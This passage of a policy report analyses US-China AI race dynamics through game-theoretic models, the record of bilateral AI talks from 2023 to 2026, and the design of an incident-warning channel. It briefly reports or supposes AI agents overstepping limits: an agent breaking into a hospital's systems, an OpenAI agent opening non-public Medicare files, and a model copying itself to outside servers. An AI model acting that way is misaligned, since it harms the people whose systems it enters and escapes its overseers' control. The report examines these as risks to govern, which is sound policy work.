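The numbers are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on a few of them. If a catastrophe were worth −300, mutual restraint would be stable from a *p* of about 0.013. If winning alone were worth 20, it would be stable only from 0.28. Lowering the value of defeat to −20 would leave the threshold at 0.10 but raise the trust needed at *p* = 0.2 from 0.55 to 0.81. A government that fears a dominant rival can therefore want mutual restraint but be unwilling to go first.

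The example also assumes that one state racing is as dangerous as two. If one were only half as dangerous, mutual restraint would require a *p* of at least 0.2. Above about 0.32, however, a state should hold back even if its rival raced, because dropping out would make a catastrophe much less likely.

Serious estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 0.10, so nobody can say with confidence which game the United States and China are in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND analysis, finds a similar pattern in a different set of games, where adding cumulative existential risk could create the conditions for cooperation.

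### What models of AI races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), losing to a rival whose AI is safe is as bad as a disaster.

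The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when *μ* is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams add to the danger, and so does information about rivals. A team that sees a rival just behind it has to cut safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing improves its odds only slightly by cutting safety, and makes its own victory more dangerous. There are exceptions, such as when capability matters little and enmity is low. It can then be safer for every team to know about all the teams than for each to know only about itself.

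In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. A state that learns it is level with its rival has a reason to cut corners, while one that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful. The paper also finds that races are mostly more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly changes the chance of winning.

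*Racing to the Precipice* does not show that states should hide information from each other, because the teams in its model have no agreement and can use information only to decide how hard to race. States with an agreement also need information to check whether the other side is keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can watch and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate *α* and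 falls with its rival's progress at rate *β*.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured as a disaster rate. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot maintain a shared safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, an endless race is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, racing and keeping the safe pace are both stable, as in a stag hunt.

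With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and safety advancing at half speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, mainly because staying within the safe limit means giving up less growth.

In one example, the disaster rate is 0.9 and the leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced immediately. Both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but that small loss is enough to keep either from slowing down first.

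Restraint is harder when each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety advances at half speed, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. A government would presumably consider deaths as well as lost profits, which should make it more willing to hold back than the firms in the model.

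### Is the race to superintelligence a stag hunt?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that each state should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. It starts from the assumption, shared by people who favour racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the very rapid progress needed to produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the developers did control the system, they might be able to use it to overthrow their own government.

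Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if its trust, the probability it assigns to the other state holding back, is above one in nine.

Another example in the same paper leads to a very different threshold. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 percent, which means trust of more than 90 percent.

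Most of the gap between 11 and 90 percent comes from the second example's assumptions that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction and that winning the race would prevent it. Many American officials may believe something close to that. Katzke and Futerman have shown that racing is dangerous on the racers' own assumptions, but a state can accept this and still think stopping is more dangerous.

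Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, fit both views into one model. A state can pause, or race and accept a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control if it wins. They compare the cost of that catastrophe, *C*, with the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gets everything and both are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. Their formulas then give the following results:

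- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser would still get 30 percent of the benefits, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state could therefore encourage its rival to hold back by promising to share its gains from AI, provided the rival believed the promise.

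Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be closer to being met than people assume, because governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, polls of Americans, the founding of safety institutes and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. This is weak evidence of how leaders in Washington and Beijing weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival.

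### How trust grows

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states in a stag hunt are more willing to cooperate when mutual restraint benefits them more, being exploited harms them less, and exploiting the other side brings less reward. He also thought that a lot depends on the weapons, because when defence is easier than attack and looks different from it, a frightened state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

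Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same chips and models can serve both. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this is hard to accept in 2026, when the most capable models are also commercial products. Repairing the software in hospitals and power stations does pass Jervis's test, because it doesn't threaten other states.

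Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed in 1962 that a state could begin to build trust with a rival on its own. It would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the rival to respond, without insisting on a particular response. The concession should be easy to check and should leave the state able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the state makes a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion and later tries again.

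In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, although no treaty required it. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts.

An earlier attempt had failed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the Americans kept testing. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987.

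Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that trust grows through costly signals, acts that an untrustworthy state would not find worth taking. A state gives up little by halting tests after it has completed a series, so a state that meant to cheat could do the same. In 1988, by contrast, Gorbachev promised to cut half a million troops and pull tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions.

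Suppose a state starts with trust of 0.4 in its rival. A trustworthy rival would take some costly step 90 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one would take it 30 percent of the time. After seeing the step, the state should raise its trust to 0.67 (0.36 divided by 0.54), which is above the threshold of 0.55 in the worked example with *p* = 0.2. A speech that both kinds of rival would give 90 percent of the time leaves trust at 0.4.

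To signal restraint credibly, a state has to give up something that a cheat needs. A sacrifice that is equally large for every state isn't enough, because a cheat can gain more from being trusted. At *p* = 0.2 in the worked example, an honest state gains 10.4 by moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint. A state that values winning at 20 instead of 10 will race if its rival restrains, and it gains 14.4 compared with a mutual race. It would therefore accept a larger sacrifice than the honest state to be trusted.

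Fudenberg and Koh suggest that AI developers could gain by giving up some secrecy and committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. An honest firm gives up some privacy, but the commitment removes the hidden head start that makes cheating worthwhile. Governments can apply the same idea to each other through inspections.

Faster news of a rival's stop is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. One example sets trust at about 8 percent, which can be enough for firms to stop because the technology is extremely dangerous. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together at the start is one possible outcome. With somewhat faster news, each firm would rather wait to see the other stop, so both race until disaster. Stopping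 first is worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because the other firm will then notice and follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it tempted each side to wait for the other.

### Where the models break down

Most of these models have two players. In the worked example with *p* = 0.2, suppose a state has five rivals instead of one, and any of them could spoil the agreement by racing. If they decide independently, the state needs trust of about 0.89 in each to reach 0.55 overall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those programmes could pay for a frontier training run today, so the number of serious racers is much smaller.

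Other states can also make restraint easier without joining the race. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would stop supplying chips and equipment to whichever side broke an agreement, and this reduced the value of winning alone from 10 to 8. Mutual restraint would then be stable once *p* reached about 0.05, instead of 0.10. The threat would work less well against a country that could make its own chips, or one that was about to win and no longer needed new ones.

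Companies' payoffs can differ from their governments'. Suppose a firm counts a catastrophe as −5, because it can lose no more than it is worth, while its government counts it as −30. With the other payoffs unchanged, mutual restraint would be stable for the government once *p* reaches 0.10, but for the firm only once *p* reaches about 0.27. For any risk between those figures, the government would want to keep an agreement that its company wanted to break. If a foreign state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the government is sincere, and a 70 percent chance that a sincere government could make its firms comply, its trust is only 0.56. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments are not single players either. A party facing an election may prefer a short-term win to a policy that serves the country for decades.

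The two sides may also disagree about *p*. Suppose Washington puts it at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.05. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and if Washington knows this, it should race too. Both can also end up racing if each puts *p* at 0.2 but thinks the other puts it at 0.05. For restraint to hold, each government has to fear a catastrophe and know that the other does too, which is one reason evidence that both can examine is worth more than private warnings. Roussel and colleagues write that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes account of beliefs about costs and timelines, but that in most race models the danger is a fact that everyone knows.

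The leader may be close to winning. If a state expected to beat its rival even when both raced, a race without a catastrophe might be worth 8 to it instead of 2. The trust it needs at *p* = 0.2 would then rise from 0.55 to 0.71. Its rival's threat to retaliate by racing later would also deter it less, because it would expect the race to be over by then.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is more willing to pause than in the worked example, and the follower is less willing. A joint pause preserves most of the leader's advantage in this model, whereas restraint in the worked example gives both sides the same payoff. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. It should then pause even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 1.4, but the follower should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader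 pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

Some experimental evidence supports worrying about the follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the size of the risk. The players were not governments, and each faced a private risk rather than a shared one. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the assumption, made by every model above, that players become more careful as the danger grows.

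The parties to an agreement must also decide what happens to the leader's advantage. In the pacing strategy Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader at some point stops or slows down to let the follower catch up, and then both advance together. Washington would probably refuse such terms. It would more readily accept terms that froze the American lead, but those would give Beijing the strongest reason to cheat.

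## Direct talks between the United States and China

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have produced a few statements of principle, a promise to keep meeting and an agreement to set up an incident channel. On the ladder of commitments described at the start of this report, these are mostly talking, though the agreement on an incident channel is a first step towards warning. The two governments have not tried to negotiate what each would give up in a joint slowdown.

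Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

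The two delegations had prepared for different conversations. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. A diplomat who specialised in North America would have had little to say about how Chinese developers test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If he had complained about chips instead, the Americans across the table had not come to bargain over trade.

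Geopolitechs offers a more charitable explanation of Beijing's choice. China seems to have treated the meeting much like earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped to steady the relationship. On that view, it made sense to send the people who manage the relationship. The two explanations are compatible, since export controls were among the things straining relations between the two countries.

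The two governments signed nothing in Geneva and issued separate readouts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, a position the United States did not endorse.

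Both sides said they wanted to continue the talks, but the second round never happened. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it was not on the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The next formal session on AI came 28 months after the first.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, where, according to the White House, both sides affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed the principle. Fudan University gives the commitment in almost the same words as the White House, so Chinese and American accounts agree on what the presidents accepted.

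The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still allow a president with ten minutes to respond to rely entirely on software that had detected incoming missiles in satellite data. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise, to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing such a decision as well as to carrying it out. Biden and Xi also set up no body to work out what human control means.

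### Beijing, May 2026

By the time of Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, AI models had become much better at breaking into computers. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had warned that AI could be used against American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

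Chinese researchers had also begun to study the risks that the Americans had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer took this to mean that concern about extreme risks was no longer one-sided. One laboratory's work is little evidence of what Xi or his ministers believe, but it does mean that China could now send people to talks who can answer technical questions, if it chose to.

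Bessent led the economic negotiations in Beijing and also spoke for the administration on AI, partly because David Sacks had left his post as White House adviser on AI in March. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors". This aim is narrower than the American one in Geneva and leaves out anything the two governments might do to each other. Fudan University considers the narrower aim useful because it gives both sides a threat they can discuss without accusing each other.

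Trump was less committed. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing.

Trump and Xi published no joint text on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced one, although Bessent and Trump had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The two governments also described the wider summit differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) writes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*,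 a collection of specialists' views from Stanford's DigiChina project, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

By July the two governments were planning official AI talks ahead of Xi's return visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) expected the talks to focus mainly on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. In May, however, Bessent had said that China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. If each government thinks the other agreed to talks out of weakness, each may expect to get better terms by waiting.

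The delegations met on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, with the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent led the American side, with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. They discussed trade and AI for about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that it was "going to be called the US-China AI dialogue". He also wanted the two sides to develop a common view of their goals and the threats they faced.

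Chinese officials gave AI much less attention in public. The report by Xinhua, the state news agency, had one sentence on it; China Daily carried the report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, under the mechanism they use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that mechanism, but the description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

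Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment did not come up in New York. The diplomats China sent to the first meeting, in Geneva, had wanted to discuss chips, and the subject divided that meeting. The trade officials it sent to New York apparently left chips out, which removed that source of division at least for the day.

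Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what he and Trump had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
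|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides had agreed to call it | Artificial intelligence |
| The dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

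The two accounts closely match in substance, which is an improvement on May, when only Beijing had formally announced a dialogue. In both, the governments commit only to discussing the risks, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

The most visible difference is the name. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" as another word for AI, so the difference probably changes little in practice, although the word's usual meaning would limit the dialogue to systems that do not yet exist. Still, the two governments promised that weekend to understand each other better, and Xinhua's announcement did not use the terminology that the White House said they had agreed on.

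The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

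Both governments left the details for later. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told a state-media commentary account that time had been very short in September, and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account's own article, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what those might be:

- a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
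- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges, so that more countries have a say.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The American and Chinese aims are fairly compatible. The main Chinese addition is a role for other countries, which Beijing had also wanted in Geneva.

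### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His account varied during the interview, which is quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

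A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would be a very different commitment from one requiring it only in the launch of major operations. Many warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a sailor approving each burst. The broader rule would seem to forbid this, while the narrower one would allow it. The narrower rule would also let a general order an invasion and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for weeks, because a human had been involved in the launch.

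In the Chinese readout, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026, citing Xinhua). He did not mention weapons or military operations. His words are consistent with Bessent's account, but they do not show that the two men discussed military decisions.

The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Beijing may have made a real commitment that it preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have overstated a friendly exchange of generalities. Until a Chinese official confirms the military part, it is safer to conclude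 only that both leaders support human control of AI in general, and that the United States believes China agreed to something more specific.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the principle but told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve each strike, and who has seen the system prove right a hundred times, may approve the next one without thinking. His approval would still satisfy every version of Bessent's wording. A useful definition would therefore have to specify which decisions require a person and how much time and information that person needs.

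### The meeting due in November

There is no public confirmation that the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for November 27 and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. It also described the September agreement as a promise to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would allow for a December meeting. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the exchange, because Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days later, still described the next dialogue as due in November. As of early December, there was no known readout, list of participants or new date.

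The silence is stronger evidence that no meeting took place if the governments were likely to publicise one. Suppose an observer had put the chance of a meeting on the 27th at 80 percent. Finding no public trace of a meeting should lower that estimate to about 29 percent if a meeting had a 90 percent chance of leaving a trace, but only to about 67 percent if it had a 50 percent chance.

Chinese officials said very little about the AI talks in September, which favours the second assumption. But Bessent spoke to reporters on the day of the New York talks and went on television the day after Shenzhen, so he would probably have mentioned another success. A postponement therefore looks somewhat likelier than a quiet meeting, but the evidence is thin. The two governments may also have saved the subject for their leaders. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days,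 according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* places it in Miami.

If the meeting was delayed, the delay would matter more for trust than for anything on the agenda. Holding a promised meeting takes little effort, so keeping the promise would have been weak evidence of trustworthiness, while breaking it without giving a reason is stronger evidence against it.

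### What talks can produce

The most modest result these talks could produce is a shared vocabulary. An American official who reports a "loss of control" may mean that a model copied itself to outside servers. A Chinese official might take the phrase to include a chatbot that gave forbidden answers, and not see why the report was urgent. Nuclear powers have had the same problem. In 2015 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, prepared by a working group that China led, which gave diplomats definitions that all five governments had accepted. The risk classification proposed for November would provide similar shared definitions for AI, without requiring either side to reveal how its models work.

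Talks also let officials get to know the people they would have to deal with in a crisis. Bessent and He have negotiated repeatedly, and each presumably has some sense of when the other is bluffing. This would help less in a technical emergency, when specialists rather than finance ministers would have to judge within an hour whether a strange burst of network traffic came from a runaway system or an intelligence agency. The two sides' specialists need to have met as well, and no published account of the New York talks names any who attended.

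Finally, a meeting between leaders gives officials permission to act. The Geneva talks followed the 2023 summit near San Francisco, and the New York talks followed the one in Beijing. The incident channel became an agreed policy only when Trump and Xi met in Washington, less than a week after Bessent proposed it to He. Without their leaders' approval, officials on either side would take a personal risk by sharing anything about AI with the rival. The consequences for an official who went beyond the agreed line could be especially severe in China.

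### Where they fail

The same dependence on leaders makes the process fragile. According to The Korea Times, Trump has leaned on personal diplomacy with Xi. A quarrel between the two men could stop the AI talks even if neither had changed his mind about AI. China has suspended useful talks over unrelated disputes before. It broke off climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

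Elections are a more predictable danger to the talks. The Geneva process did not survive the change from Biden to Trump, and Chinese officials restarted their numbering of the talks from one in September 2026. Nothing agreed so far is a treaty, so Trump's successor could drop all of it without anyone's approval after his term ends in January 2029. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Republicans' setbacks in the November midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Beijing is nonetheless preparing for a different Congress. A senior Chinese diplomat in Washington said his embassy would meet newly elected members, and UA.News reported that it plans to approach both parties.

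Putting finance officials in charge has advantages. A vice premier far outranks the foreign ministry department that led the Chinese side in Geneva. The New York talks were also the eighth round of trade consultations, so the AI dialogue began with a working routine. Bessent also has good reason to care about AI that can attack banks.

But negotiators have to divide their time between AI, tariffs and minerals. In the September session they also had to prepare a summit, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, so it is unsurprising that the Chinese side ran out of time for AI. Combining the issues also makes it easier to trade one for another, since a negotiator who is losing on tariffs can postpone the AI session in protest.

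Bessent's other duties create a further problem. In the CNBC interview about military AI, he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that Washington was restricting China's remote access to advanced chips. His Chinese counterparts work alongside the commerce ministry, which had just objected to those restrictions. Singer says the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for safety commitments, but Fudan University calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If Chinese negotiators share Fudan's view, the Geneva mismatch has only been postponed. Selling the chips would be a costly signal, as described in the previous section, but Washington refuses because it would also strengthen China.

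Talks between the two militaries offer a model for a more durable arrangement. Their defence ministries signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998 that provides for regular meetings, which have continued, with interruptions, under five American presidents. A working group under that agreement met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while the leaders were in Shenzhen, to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. Earlier that month, defence officials met for two days in Washington to discuss crisis communications. The officials in these talks would be better placed than the Treasury to settle which military decisions must involve a human, but agreement would probably take time. The Korea Times reports that progress on a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has been slow, partly because officials in the Trump administration disagree with one another.

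## Warning another government of an AI incident

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 was still not working in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that the two governments had until then relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not say which incidents either side should report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A warning has to pass through many people, and it could be held up at almost any point while these questions remain open.

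### From detection to closure

Suppose an American company sends an AI agent to collect health statistics online, and the agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts down its admissions system. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two governments to focus on accidents roughly like this one.

The company has to notice the incident first. It may be running thousands of agents at once, and its staff cannot read everything they do. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among the main weaknesses in how the world handles AI incidents. Open-weight models, which Chinese developers favour, are even harder to monitor because the developer cannot see what other people's copies are doing. A Chinese company may therefore have nothing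 to report even when its own model caused the damage.

The company then has to tell its own government. By July 2025, only China and the European Union required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, California and New York have since passed their own laws, but no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Lee and Hedlin add that China splits oversight among its internet regulator, its industry ministry and several other agencies. A report could easily reach Chinese officials who have nothing to do with the channel.

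Officials must next decide whether the event is serious enough to warn the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to online systems in either country. Chan would look for serious physical or economic harm. *Incident reporting*, an unofficial memo, includes disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour among its criteria. The hospital accident would meet Triolo's test immediately, but might not meet Chan's until the hospital had to turn patients away.

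A low threshold for warnings could lead officials to overlook the important ones. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A duty officer who had read 100 harmless notices might skim the next one. But if officials wait for proof of serious harm, the other government may find the intrusion first and draw its own conclusions. The two governments could avoid both problems by putting minor cases in a weekly list and keeping urgent alerts for incidents affecting hospitals, power grids, military systems or other critical infrastructure.

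The message can be short. *Incident reporting* suggests a summary of the failure, its impact, whether anyone has contained it and what will follow, together with a model card, the developer's description of the model. For the hospital, the sender might write that a company's research agent entered a named system at 03:10 Beijing time, that the company stopped it at 05:40, that no government ordered the operation and that engineers don't yet know whether the agent changed any records. Saying that this is still unknown lets the sender give the warning on time without making a guess it may have to retract.

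A warning sent during working hours in Washington arrives at night in Beijing, so a duty officer has to be awake to receive it. The officer also needs enough technical knowledge to see why the message is urgent and enough authority to wake a minister. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, and plays a role in diplomacy.

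The Chinese officer would then ask, for example, whether the agent is still running and whether it entered any other systems. The American officer may not know, and the company's lawyers may want it to say as little as possible. Some honest answers would also be risky. An exact account of how the agent got in would help the hospital repair its software, but it would also show Chinese intelligence what American models can do.

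Each side would probably respond separately, with the company shutting down its agent and the hospital disconnecting the affected machines. They could still hinder each other, for example if the hospital wiped a machine that held the only evidence of where the agent went next. If a copy were running on rented servers in Malaysia, neither government could switch it off, and they would need help from Malaysia, which would be outside a two-country channel.

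Finally, both sides have to agree that the incident is over. If they never do, security staff may stay on alert for weeks, and the next harmless fault will look more like an attack. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, is one of several designs for a channel from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It includes consultation and review after each incident, which would let the sender supply facts it lacked on the first day.

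### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The table uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

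| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 days |
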